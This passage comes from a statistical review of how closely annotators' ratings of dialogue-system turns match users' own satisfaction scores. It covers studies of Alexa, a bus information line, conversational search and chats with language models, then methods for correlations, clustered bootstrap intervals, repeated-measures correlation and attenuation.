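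They also ran a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the scores in one set tend to be higher than those in the other, and found a statistically significant difference. They did not report which group gave higher scores, or by how much. With almost 3,000 exchanges, even a trivial difference could be statistically significant, so the result is of little use to a developer.

The rule that both sets of ratings start at 5 affects more than the first exchange of each call, because a score that starts at the top can only stay there or fall. Two raters whose scores both decline will correlate even if they react to different events. Suppose they rate a call with six exchanges like this:

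| Exchange | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Expert | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The user lowers the score at the third and fifth exchanges, and the expert lowers it at the second, fourth and sixth. They never lower it at the same exchange, yet their scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.86. A researcher can check for this mismatch by correlating the changes in score from one exchange to the next, which gives −1 here.

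Ultes and colleagues did not report such a check. Some of the shared decline must be real agreement, because scores should fall further in bad calls than in good ones. But the 0.66 doesn't measure how well experts can pick out the exchange that annoyed the caller.

Ultes and colleagues then tried to predict users' scores from experts' scores. They trained classifiers on measurements from the logs, such as the speech recognizer's confidence and the number of times the caller had interrupted. Some classifiers learned from users' scores and others from experts' scores, but all of them had to predict the users' scores. The type of classifier that did best when it learned from users had these results:

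| Trained on | Average hit rate | Kappa | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' scores | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Experts' scores | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

The hit rate is the share of exchanges with a given user score for which the classifier predicted exactly that score, averaged over the five scores. Guessing would give 0.20. The classifier trained on experts' ratings ranked exchanges almost as well as the one trained on users' ratings, but it was much worse at predicting the exact score. A more elaborate method, which updated its estimate of the caller's satisfaction after every exchange, reached a hit rate of at most 0.35.

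Ultes and colleagues had hoped for better results, but they still recommended using expert ratings instead of user ratings in general. Their strongest reason is that the two ratings are correlated. A system that adapts during a call has to detect when the call is getting worse, and whether the caller would have rated it 2 or 3 hardly matters. The cost and nuisance of asking callers are good reasons too.

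Their other reasons are weaker. Classifiers predicted experts' scores more accurately than users' scores, with a kappa of 0.68 against 0.51. But scores from raters who follow sixteen rules should be easier to predict, whether or not the rules describe what satisfies callers. Classifiers trained on experts' scores also predicted users' scores better than chance, but that is not enough to show that experts' scores can replace users' scores. One bus line, with callers in a laboratory, is weak support for a recommendation about dialogue systems in general.

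### Search conversations

In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), Chu, Ai and colleagues had users bring their own questions. Over 45 days, 51 users held 1,131 dialogues with 25 people who acted as search assistants, looking things up online and writing the replies. The researchers used people because they thought existing systems weren't good enough. After each dialogue, the user reread it and scored every turn, then the whole dialogue, from 0 to 4. Nine annotators, working in groups of three, also read the full dialogue before scoring its turns, and tried to judge them from the user's point of view.

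This avoids two weaknesses of the Alexa and bus studies, since the users had real needs and did not have to interrupt the conversation to rate it. But they already knew how the dialogue had ended when they rated each turn. Almost all the participants were students or staff aged 18 to 35, and a person typed the assistant's replies, so its faults were those of a human typist.

Chu and colleagues first looked at how users' scores compared with the annotators' votes. Since people often seemed unsure whether to give a 3 (satisfactory) or a 4 (highly satisfactory), they also tried merging grades:

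| User's score for the turn | Five grades | 3 and 4 merged | Satisfied or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as all three annotators, when they agreed | 71% | 91% | 90% |
| Same as the majority, when they split two to one | 55% | 65% | 66% |
| Same as the minority | 30% | 23% | 34% |
| Same as neither | 16% | 12% | 0% |

With only two grades, users agreed with the lone annotator on about a third of the turns where annotators disagreed. Chu and colleagues conclude that majority voting may not suit this kind of conversation. But the majority matched the user about twice as often as the minority did, so it is still the better choice when a single score is needed. Unanimous scores are much more reliable than those from a split vote, and storing only the majority's score loses the record of which turns were unanimous.

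The percentages in the merged columns should be read with some caution, because merging grades makes chance matches more common and Chu and colleagues did not correct for them.

The annotators also reconsidered the scores they disagreed about, first alone and then after seeing the others' scores. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, rose from −0.13 to 0.37 for turns. The share of turns on which the annotators' median score matched the user's rose only from 39% to 42%.

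Each group of annotators then met to discuss their differences over the whole-dialogue ratings. With grades 3 and 4 merged, their agreement with each other rose from a kappa of 0.12 to 0.99, but their agreement with users rose only from 62% to 63%.

(The 39% is too low to be the match rate for all turns, given that users agreed with even a split majority 55% of the time. Judging by the decimals, it seems to describe a subset of 682 turns, and the dialogue figures a subset of 159 dialogues. These were probably the items on which annotators had disagreed. The kappas may come from the same items, which would explain how one could be negative when the annotators' scores were mostly close.)

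Annotators did better at ranking turns. Chu and colleagues took pairs of turns to which the same user had given different scores, so that differences in strictness between users could not affect the result. The annotators' original scores put 74% of these pairs in the user's order, or 81% with grades 3 and 4 merged. Random guessing would get half of them right. Two rounds of revision raised the figures slightly, to 75% and 84%. But when a senior annotator read everyone's reasons and set the final scores, both figures fell to 72%. Chu and colleagues suspected noise in the ratings.

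They then studied 33 dialogues in which the user's and the annotators' scores were at least two points apart. The user's score was lower in 29 of them. Eight of these users said the replies were too short to contain enough useful information, and three said they were too long. Others found the replies one-sided, rude, out of date or slow, and eight gave no reason. The annotators gave the lower score in the other four dialogues, and in one of those the user had noticed the same faults but gave a high score anyway.

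In most of the large disagreements, therefore, the annotators thought the conversation was fine and the user did not. This is the worse kind of mistake for a team that reads logs to find unhappy users. Annotators can't see how much the user wanted to know, so they can't reliably tell whether the length of a reply suited the user.

*Evaluating the Cranfield Paradigm for Conversational Search Systems* (Fu, Yilmaz and Lipani, 2022) made a similar comparison, using conversations based on SQuAD, a large collection of reading-comprehension questions. In the Cranfield paradigm, which is common in research on search engines, third parties judge results on behalf of the people searching. According to Chu and colleagues, the study found that users and crowd workers agreed only weakly but that their ratings had similar patterns, which they thought was consistent with their own findings. These two results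 are compatible because ratings can correlate without agreeing.

### Chats with language models

Chu and colleagues finished collecting their dialogues in January 2022, before assistants built on large language models were in wide use. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of whether people prefer a system that talks the way they do. In it, 39 crowd workers chatted with two large language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In half of the 314 dialogues, the user described an emotional experience and the model tried to respond with empathy. In the other half, the user asked about a topic such as the piano, and the model answered with information from Wikipedia and similar sources.

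Each dialogue had about ten turns. Afterwards, the user rated it as a whole from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how much they liked it and how similar the system's style was to their own. For 96 of the dialogues, three other crowd workers answered the same questions as if they had been the user. Numaya and colleagues averaged these workers' scores and calculated the Spearman correlation with the user's answer:

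| Question | Emotional chats | Chats about a topic |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Consistency | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Similarity of style | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| Empathy (emotional) or engagement (topic) | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Only the 0.35 is statistically significant. In one of the emotional chats, a user mentioned a big move in two weeks, and the system said that was exciting and asked how the user felt about it. The user rated the dialogue 1 for preference, while the annotators' average was 3.67.

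In another dialogue, about preparing taxes, the system kept saying things like "Ah" and "huh". The user rated similarity of style 2, but the annotators rated it 4, 4 and 5. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user had felt obliged to adapt to the system's casual tone. The user and the system sounded alike to the annotators, who may have focused on the later part of the dialogue.

The choice of rater would have changed the study's conclusion. Users' ratings of style correlated strongly with their own preference, at 0.75 in the emotional chats and 0.67 in the others. The annotators' ratings of style correlated with users' preference at only −0.19 and 0.19, so a researcher who had relied on them would have decided that style hardly matters. (The 0.75 and 0.67 may be somewhat too high, because a user in a good mood is likely to give higher scores on every question.)

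In the topic chats, annotators' consistency scores correlated more strongly with users' preference (0.47) than annotators' own preference scores did (0.35). It may be easier to judge whether a system contradicts itself than to imagine liking a conversation one did not have. But 0.47 was the highest of several correlations, and the same correlation was only 0.17 in the emotional chats.

The study is a limited test of turn ratings because it covers whole dialogues, and liking a chat is not quite the same as being satisfied with an answer. The annotators also agreed poorly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another statistic that corrects for chance) below 0.25 on every question. Numaya and colleagues did draw the dialogues evenly from the users' five scores for style, so the near-zero correlations for style can't be due to the dialogues all having similar user scores.

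Two studies from 2026 come close to comparing annotators with users turn by turn for modern assistants, but each lacks one of the two groups. Wang and colleagues compared users' own scores for 6,474 turns with scores from language models rather than human annotators. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer on someone's behalf, used human annotators, but its users were simulated.

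### The results side by side

| Study | Annotators | Users | What they rated | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodigutla and colleagues, RQ | 3 | 8 | 950 turns with Alexa | Correlation | 0.76 |
| Bodigutla and colleagues, IQ | 3 | 8 | 700 turns with Alexa | Correlation | 0.32 (0.36 in August) |
| Ultes and colleagues | Advanced students | 38 | 2,897 exchanges with a bus line | Spearman correlation | 0.66 |
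| | | | | Weighted kappa | 0.5 |
| Chu and colleagues | 9, in groups of 3 | 51 | Turns with a human-played search assistant | Same score as the user, when annotators were unanimous | 71% |
| | | | | Same score as the user, when they split two to one | 55% |
| | | | | Pairs of turns in the user's order | 74% |
| Numaya and colleagues | 3 per dialogue | 39 | 96 whole dialogues with language models | Spearman correlation, preference | 0.14 and 0.35 |
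| | | | | Spearman correlation, style | −0.28 and 0.01 |

The correlations and the percentages are easier to compare after a rough conversion. If scores followed a bell curve and never tied, annotators whose scores correlate with users' scores at *r* would put this share of pairs in the user's order:

share = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

This gives 77% for RQ on Alexa, 73% for the bus line, and 60% for IQ on Alexa. By this measure, Chu and colleagues' 74% is about as good as the bus line result, although their repeated warnings about the gap between annotators and users make it sound worse. The conversion probably makes their annotators look slightly better than they were, because Chu and colleagues left out pairs that the user had scored equally, which tend to be the closest calls.

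### Why the results differ

The difference is partly due to what the users were doing. Annotators' ratings correlated most closely with users' satisfaction for simple commands and least closely for sympathy. Someone who tells a voice assistant to play a song is mostly satisfied if the song plays, and an annotator can hear whether it does, but there is no such outcome to judge by when someone describes a surprise birthday party to a chatbot.

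Müller and colleagues found something similar when they compared annotators with each other. They had crowd workers rate 200 film-recommendation chats on 18 qualities, using a single question for each. The reliability of one worker's rating, where 1 is perfect, was 0.30 for satisfaction and accuracy, but only 0.15 for rapport and 0.12 for humanness. They had no ratings from the users, so they could not tell whether the workers were right about satisfaction, but workers who disagreed about rapport can't all have been right about how the user felt.

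The task can't be the whole explanation, because annotators used IQ on both the bus line and Alexa, and the correlation was 0.66 for the bus line but 0.32 for Alexa. Alexa's users moved between subjects, and the annotators could not tell where one task ended, while the bus line offered one kind of service. Every bus line call also started at a rating of 5 for both groups, which may have raised the correlation, so some of this gap could come from the rating rules rather than the systems.

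How well annotators' ratings match users' also depends on the wording of the question. For simple commands, asking whether a response met the request, as in RQ, is nearly the same as asking whether it satisfied the user. Numaya and colleagues instead asked annotators how they would have felt in the user's place, which encourages annotators to answer by their own tastes.

Asking more detailed questions may not help when annotators misjudge a user's satisfaction. In Müller and colleagues' data, ratings of satisfaction, trust, and intention to use or buy were so closely correlated that the workers seemed to be repeating one overall impression. An annotator who misjudged the user's satisfaction would then probably misjudge the user's trust and future use too.

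How well annotators can detect a failure depends on what they can see and hear. The RQ annotators listened to recordings and could use the user's next words as evidence. The annotators in the search study also read whole dialogues, but most users who found a reply too short probably didn't say so in the chat. Annotators reading a log may also miss that a reply is out of date unless they check the facts.

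In *PersonaCUABench*, two annotators rated agents' work on 22 tasks without seeing the original statement of what the user needed. Their scores agreed better with those of an automated outside judge (weighted kappas of 0.52 and 0.60) than with those of a simulated user who knew the full need. The simulated user's scores also separated successful work from failures better. This suggests that outsiders can agree with each other because they all lack the same information, though the study used a simulated user rather than a real one.

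The choice of statistic can make the same set of annotators' ratings seem to match users' ratings well or poorly. For the difficult turns in the search study, the annotators' original scores matched the user's exactly 39% of the time. Merging the top two grades raises the match rate to 68%.

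## How certain a reported correlation is

Bodigutla and colleagues gave 95% confidence intervals for their prediction models, such as 0.79 ± 0.04 for the correlation between predictions and annotators' ratings in multi-turn conversations. They gave no interval for the correlation of 0.76 between annotators' and users' ratings, although it came from only eight people. A reader can estimate one from the published numbers, but the estimate depends mostly on what counts as an independent observation.

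### Pearson, Spearman and tied scores

If *x* is the annotators' score for a turn, *y* is the user's, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, Pearson's correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Spearman's rho has the same formula, with each score replaced by its rank R and each average by the average rank:

ρ = Σ(R(xᵢ) − R̄)(R(yᵢ) − R̄) / √[Σ(R(xᵢ) − R̄)² · Σ(R(yᵢ) − R̄)²]

On a five-point scale, most turns tie with many others, and tied turns share the average of the ranks they occupy. Textbooks often give a shortcut, ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)], where *d* is the difference between a turn's two ranks, but it is only correct when there are no ties. In the earlier example, the annotator rated four turns 5, 5, 4, 5 and the user rated them 5, 5, 5, 4. For each rater, the three 5s share rank 3 and the 4 has rank 1. The full formula gives −0.33, while the shortcut gives +0.20,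 which has the wrong sign.

Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients can differ widely when ratings are skewed. For example, suppose two raters score 18 turns, and both give a 1 to the same two disastrous turns. They give the other 16 turns 4s and 5s with no relation to each other, so that each of the four combinations occurs four times. Pearson's r is 0.84, because the two disasters are far from the average and contribute most of the covariance. Spearman's rho is 0.36, because a disaster is only a few ranks below a 4. Pearson's is more useful to a developer who wants to find disasters, and Spearman's to one who wants to rank all the turns. It is best to report both, with a table of how often each pair of scores occurred.

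Pearson's r also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which is doubtful for labels like "terrible" and "bad". Averaging three annotators' ratings gives a finer scale, but it doesn't make the steps equal or remove the skew. Bonett and Wright (2000) warn in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* that heavy tails can seriously distort the sampling behaviour of Pearson's r, and suggest a rank correlation when the scores don't follow a bell curve.

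Because both coefficients ignore differences in generosity, a researcher whose ratings will feed a fixed cutoff or an estimate of the share of satisfied users should add the mean difference and a weighted kappa. With the weights that Ultes and colleagues used, w = |x − y| / 4 on a five-point scale, weighted kappa is

κ_w = 1 − (average w observed) / (average w expected by chance)

In the dialogue about the hits and the evening appointment, the annotator rated every turn one point higher than the user did. The correlation was 1, but weighted kappa was 0.38 and the mean difference was +1. The mean difference is the most useful of these for correcting the scores, since the developer can subtract it from the annotator's ratings.

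### What "significant at 95%" means

Bodigutla and colleagues describe a correlation of 0.76 as significant "at 95% confidence interval". This means that if the true correlation were zero, a sample correlation at least that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true correlation is probably close to 0.76, or that 0.76 is high enough for a particular purpose.

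The usual test, as given in SAS's *The CORR Procedure*, converts the correlation to

t = r · √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 950 independent turns, a correlation of 0.76 gives a *t* of about 36, far above the 1.96 needed for statistical significance. But a correlation of 0.064 would also be significant, and ratings that weakly correlated with user satisfaction would be useless for measuring it. Strong correlations need very little data to reach significance. MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests* includes a rule of thumb that 8/r² observations give at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, which is 14 turns for a correlation of 0.76.

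### The interval around 0.76

A confidence interval gives the range of true correlations that are reasonably compatible with the data. The standard method goes back to Fisher's *On the "Probable Error" of a Coefficient of Correlation* (1921). A correlation can't exceed 1, so when the true value is high, sample values have more room to fall below it than to rise above it. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale so that sample values spread almost evenly on both sides, and by about the same amount whatever the true correlation is. For 950 independent turns, the calculation goes as follows:

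1. Transform the correlation: z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.76 / 0.24) = 0.996.
2. Find the standard error: 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√947 = 0.0325.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors each way, to 0.933 and 1.060.
4. Transform both ends back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1), which gives 0.73 and 0.79.

For Spearman's rho, Bonett and Wright multiply the standard error by √(1 + r²/2). Since the type of the 0.76 correlation is unclear, here are both versions, along with what happens if sessions or users are the independent units:

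| Independent unit | Number | Interval if Pearson | Interval if Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 950 | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.73 to 0.79 |
| Session | 120 | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.66 to 0.83 |
| User | 8 | 0.12 to 0.95 | 0.00 to 0.96 |

The count of 120 sessions assumes that each of the eight users pursued all 15 goals, in one session each. The intervals are only illustrative bounds, because Bodigutla and colleagues did not report how closely turns from the same user or session resembled each other. The last row treats a user's 119 or so turns as no more informative than one, which is surely too pessimistic. It also applies the method to only eight observations, whereas Bonett and Wright, citing earlier work, recommend it for Pearson's r only with at least 25. The first row is too optimistic, and a statistics program will produce it unless the analyst specifies which turns came from the same user.

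If scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.12 would mean that annotators put about 54% of pairs of turns in the same order as the user did, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. A correlation of 0.95 would raise that to about 90%.

The bus line result, a Spearman correlation of 0.66, has an interval of 0.64 to 0.68 if all 2,897 exchanges are independent, and 0.40 to 0.82 if only the 38 callers are. The estimate is lower than Alexa's, but a reader can be more confident that the true correlation isn't very low.

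### Why turns are not independent

Ratings are clustered when they fall into groups of similar ratings. A user who dislikes the assistant's voice may rate every turn low, and one who keeps repeating a failing request produces a run of nearly identical bad turns. The tenth such turn adds little information beyond the first two or three. Bland and Altman (1994), in *Correlation, regression, and repeated data*, point out that medical measurements usually vary much more between people than within one person, so an analysis has to account for both kinds of variation.

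The effect of the clustering depends on the number of turns per user and on how similar those turns are. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, simulated data in 5 to 30 groups of 30 observations, in which both the predictor and the errors were similar within a group. An ordinary test that ignored the groups rejected a true hypothesis 43 to 50% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

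Researchers who evaluate automatic scores for written summaries have a similar problem. They have several systems summarize the same documents and correlate the automatic scores with people's. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, calculated confidence intervals for such correlations. One of their datasets has 1,600 summaries from only 16 systems. For ROUGE-2, a popular score that counts word pairs shared with a reference summary, the interval for the correlation across systems was −0.09 to 0.84. Adding more documents for the same 16 systems would not have narrowed it much, just as adding more turns from the same eight users wouldn't settle how well annotators can judge other users.

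### Resampling whole users

With the raw ratings, a researcher can do better than guess at the number of independent observations. The bootstrap imitates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the data. For clustered ratings, it has to draw whole users:

1. Keep each user's turns together, with both scores for every turn.
2. Draw eight users at random with replacement. The draw might be users 1, 1, 3, 4, 4, 4, 7 and 8.
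3. Put together all the turns of the users drawn. User 4's turns go in three times, and user 2's not at all.
4. Calculate the correlation between annotators' and users' scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times and sort the results. The values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% are the ends of a 95% interval.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* includes R code for drawing samples from nested data like these.

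Drawing single turns instead would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent. In *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, a study of a diagnostic test for pigs, simulated intervals from drawing single observations contained the true value only 63 to 82% of the time, instead of the intended 95%, when animals differed strongly from each other. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, avoids this mistake by using 10,000 resamples of clusters for most of its intervals. For one set of results, where only the overall rates had been kept, it calculates the interval as if there were 52 observations, the number of prompts, instead of 670, the number of responses. The user row in the table above applies the same cautious rule to the Alexa study.

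Resampling users works less well when there are few of them. Field and Welsh (2007), in *Bootstrapping clustered data*, showed that the method estimates variance correctly under two common models of clustered data, but their result holds as the number of clusters, here users, grows large. Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, complain that researchers often overlook the need for many clusters. A common rule of thumb is thirty to fifty clusters, according to *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018).

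Eight users can form only 6,435 different resamples, and an average resample includes about five of the eight. Each user is missing from about a third of the resamples, so a single unusual person can split the results into two clumps. More importantly, resampling can't show how well annotators would judge the satisfaction of a kind of user who wasn't among the eight. With so few users, the interval will often be too narrow.

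Cameron and colleagues got better results with a "wild" bootstrap, which fits a regression line, leaves the predictor unchanged, and, for each cluster, randomly keeps or flips the signs of all the errors together. In their simulations this brought false rejections close to 5%, even with six clusters in one case. Because this method tests the slope of the line, a researcher would have to predict users' scores from annotators' scores instead of reporting only a correlation. With eight users, it is also worth printing each user's correlation, and the overall correlation with each user left out in turn, so that readers can see whether it falls, for example, from 0.76 to 0.5 without user 3.

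The Alexa users also shared goals, which adds a second kind of clustering. If a goal was easy to judge, it was probably easy for all eight users. A researcher can draw users and goals separately and keep the sessions in which a drawn user pursued a drawn goal. Deutsch and colleagues tried the equivalent with systems and documents, calculating intervals from half the data and checking whether they contained the correlation in the other half. For the correlation across systems, the intervals contained it in 82 to 98% of trials, depending on the dataset, when they drew both systems and documents, and in 58 to 70% when they drew only documents. They aimed for 95%, which is too strict because the correlation in the other half has its own sampling error. A correct interval should contain it about 83% of the time if the halves are equally informative, which is still well above the rate from drawing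 only documents.

### Within users and between users

A correlation over all turns mixes two questions. One is whether annotators can tell which of a user's turns satisfied that user most. The other is whether they can tell which users were more satisfied overall. In this invented example, three users rated four turns each:

| User | Annotator's scores | User's scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
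| A, who asks for songs | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 5, 4, 5, 4 | 0 |
| B, who sets reminders | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 4, 3 | 0 |
| C, who plans trips | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0 |
| All 12 turns together | | | 0.73 |

All of the 0.73 correlation comes from differences between the users' averages, which are 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 for both raters. The annotator can't tell which turns any of these users liked, even though the correlation is almost as high as the Alexa result. A company could use the annotator's ratings to see that trip planning goes worse than music, but not to find the response that annoyed user C.

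Pooling turns from different users can also make the correlation too low. Suppose an annotator rates a generous user's turns 4, 3 and 2, and the user rates them 5, 4 and 3. The annotator rates a stricter user's turns 5, 4 and 3, and that user rates them 3, 2 and 1. The correlation is perfect for each user but only 0.13 for all six turns together.

This happens with real data too. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations*, analyzed 47 paired measurements of acidity and carbon dioxide from eight people. The correlation was −0.07 over all 47 pairs and −0.51 within people. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, give an example in which the sign changes. For 11 participants in a visual search task, the correlation between response time and accuracy was 0.38 over all their blocks of trials and −0.41 within people. The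 negative correlation within people is unexpected, because people usually make more mistakes when they hurry.

A negative correlation between accuracy and response time means that people were less accurate when they were slower. Bakdash and Marusich describe the negative figure as the opposite, the familiar trade-off in which faster responses are less accurate. Plotting the data before interpreting a correlation's sign can help prevent this mistake.

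Bakdash and Marusich recommend repeated-measures correlation for the question within users. It fits a line for each user, with the same slope for everyone but a different height, and compares the variation that the common slope explains with the variation left over:

r_rm = √[SS_slope / (SS_slope + SS_error)]

SS stands for a sum of squares, and the result takes the sign of the slope. A researcher can get the same number by subtracting each user's averages from that user's two sets of scores and calculating Pearson's r on what remains. This correlation is 0 for the songs, reminders and trips, and 1 for the generous and strict users. To measure the correlation between users, a researcher can correlate the users' averages, but with eight users the estimate will be very uncertain.

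Repeated-measures correlation (r_rm) removes differences in generosity between users, but eight users are still a small sample. Its standard interval would have 941 degrees of freedom for the Alexa ratings (950 turns, minus one for each user and one for the slope), so it would be about as narrow as an interval that treats the turns as independent. The bootstrap in Bakdash and Marusich's software resamples observations within each person, so every resample includes the same people. To generalize to other users, a researcher should instead resample whole users and calculate r_rm in each resample.

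A mixed model can handle more of the structure at once. For turn *i* of user *j*, a simple version is

user's score = a + uⱼ + (b + vⱼ) · annotator's score + error

Here *uⱼ* is how generous the user is, and *vⱼ* is how much more or less closely that user's scores follow the annotators' than the average user's do. The model can include similar terms for sessions and goals. To separate the two questions, the researcher should enter the annotators' average rating for each user and each turn's difference from that average as separate predictors. Bakdash and Marusich note that estimating such variation typically takes at least five groups, and that models with varying slopes need more data. Eight users are just enough to fit the simple version, but too few to estimate precisely how much users differ.

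### Comparing two correlations

To compare correlations from two independent samples, a researcher transforms both and divides the difference by its standard error:

(z₁ − z₂) / √[1/(n₁ − 3) + 1/(n₂ − 3)]

For RQ's correlation of 0.76 on 950 turns and IQ's 0.32 on 700, the test statistic is 0.66 / 0.050, or about 13. This is above the threshold of 1.96, so the difference is significant. With 120 independent sessions for each scheme, the statistic would be about 5, which is still significant. With eight users, it would be about 1, which is not.

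The formula doesn't quite apply, because the same eight users apparently rated turns in both halves of the study. If annotators found the same users hard to read under both schemes, the difference between the two correlations could be more certain than the user-level calculation suggests. Resampling whole users and calculating that difference in each resample would check this.

Even a highly significant difference would not show that RQ is the better scheme. It would make chance an unlikely explanation, but the two halves of the study differed in more than the scheme, and those other differences could explain some or all of the gap. A new study could randomly assign each user's goals to the two user questions and have every annotator use both schemes, half starting with RQ and half with IQ.

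When two sets of annotators have scored the same turns, a researcher can use a permutation test to compare how well each set's scores correlate with the users' scores. The researcher puts both sets on a common scale, swaps scores between them at random, and recalculates the difference between the two correlations. If few random swaps give a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Because the turns are clustered by user, the annotators' scores for all of a user's turns should be swapped together. With eight users, there are 256 possible patterns of swaps, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is about 0.004.

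Deutsch and colleagues found that a permutation test detected real differences between summary scores more often than a bootstrap test did. Williams' test, a common way to compare correlations that share one variable, detected almost none in their simulation. They think the test has little power when correlations are moderate, as those between annotators' and users' ratings often are.

Testing many pairs of scores can also produce false positives. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) compares 20 automatic summary scores, which makes 190 pairs. If no pair truly differed, tests at the 5% level would still find nine or ten differences on average. A team that tries several annotation schemes and reports the best one has the same problem on a smaller scale, and should confirm the result on new users.

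### Planning a study

Before collecting ratings, the researcher should decide on the lowest correlation that would be useful for their purpose. For example, if scores roughly follow a bell curve, annotators need a correlation of about 0.6 to put at least 70% of pairs of turns in the user's order. A study with that aim succeeds if the lower end of the interval is above 0.6. A researcher who chooses the minimum afterwards can too easily settle on whatever the annotators achieved.

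If the true correlation is 0.76, the number of independent observations needed for an 80% chance of success is

n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / (0.996 − 0.693)]² ≈ 89

where 0.996 and 0.693 are the transformed values of 0.76 and 0.6. That is over six times the 14 needed to show that the correlation isn't zero. Researchers who have no minimum in mind can aim for an interval of a certain width. For a 95% interval 0.1 wide, Bonett and Wright calculate that Pearson's r needs 205 observations if the correlation is about 0.8, 404 if it is 0.7 and 1,274 if it is 0.3. Spearman's rho needs somewhat more.

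All of these numbers assume independent observations. A common approximation for clustered data, which comes from work on regression slopes, is

effective number = total turns / [1 + (m − 1) · d]

Here *m* is the number of turns per user, and *d* is the similarity of annotators' scores within a user multiplied by the similarity of the errors within a user, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A pilot study can give a rough value for *d*. If it is 0.1, and the correlation comes out at 0.76, the same number of turns can give quite different intervals:

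| Users | Turns per user | Total turns | Effective number | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 119 | 950 | 74 | 0.64 to 0.84 |
| 38 | 25 | 950 | 279 | 0.71 to 0.81 |
| 95 | 10 | 950 | 500 | 0.72 to 0.79 |

More turns from the same eight users would hardly help, since the effective number can never exceed 8 / 0.1, or 80. Thirty users with ten turns each would give an effective number of 158 from 300 turns. That is twice the information for less than a third of the annotation work, although recruiting and instructing thirty people costs more than recruiting and instructing eight. The approximation also assumes that annotators judge every user's satisfaction equally well, and if they don't, there is even more reason to add users.

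Users should contribute similar numbers of turns where possible, because one user with 300 turns can dominate the correlation. Unequal numbers also make bootstrap samples vary in size. *A Proportional Random Effect Block Bootstrap for General Clustered Data* (2025) proposes a method that keeps the total fixed. Limiting the number of turns per goal is simpler, but it cuts off the longest failures, so the researcher should set the limit high enough to keep most of them.

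An interval that includes the minimum acceptable correlation is inconclusive. If the minimum is 0.6, the Alexa study shows a high enough correlation if turns or sessions are independent, but is inconclusive if only users are. It would be sensible to recruit more users before deciding whether to rely on the annotators.

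## How rater noise and a narrow range of quality change the correlation

Recruiting more users would make the correlation of 0.76 more certain, but it wouldn't show whether 0.76 is high. The fixed cutoffs researchers often use to call a correlation strong or weak are misleading here, because equally good annotators can reach 0.76 on one set of turns and 0.50 on another. A correlation falls when either set of ratings contains random error or when nearly all the turns are of similar quality.

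### Random error in the ratings

A user may rate a response 3 today and would have rated it 4 tomorrow. An annotator may mishear a word. Such errors spread the scores out, but they don't make annotators' scores follow users' scores any more closely. Since a correlation divides what the two sets of scores have in common by how widely each is spread, random error pulls it towards zero. This is attenuation, and Charles Spearman published the formula for it in 1904:

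observed r = true r · √(annotators' reliability · users' reliability)

Reliability here is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that would reappear if people rated the same turns again. If the annotators' ratings and the users' ratings each had a reliability of 0.7, the correlation between them would be only 0.7 even if the annotators understood the users perfectly.

Averaging several annotators cancels some of their errors. If one annotator's reliability is r₁, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* annotators:

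r_k = k · r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) · r₁]

Averaging scores from many raters can make them much more reliable. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a single rater's fluency scores for language learners had a reliability of only 0.371, but the average of 80 raters' scores had a reliability of 0.979.

### Correcting the Alexa correlations

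The three RQ annotators in the Alexa study correlated with each other at 0.94, which can serve as an estimate of one annotator's reliability. For the average of all three, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 2.82 / 2.88, or about 0.98. The averaged ratings therefore contain almost no random error, and even an unlimited number of equally reliable annotators would raise the correlation with users' ratings only from 0.76 to 0.77.

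Most of the random error must then be on the users' side. Bodigutla and colleagues did not report how reliable the users' scores were, and each score came from one person. A reader can only try different values:

| Assumed reliability of users' scores | RQ, corrected from 0.76 | IQ, corrected from 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
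| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.69 |

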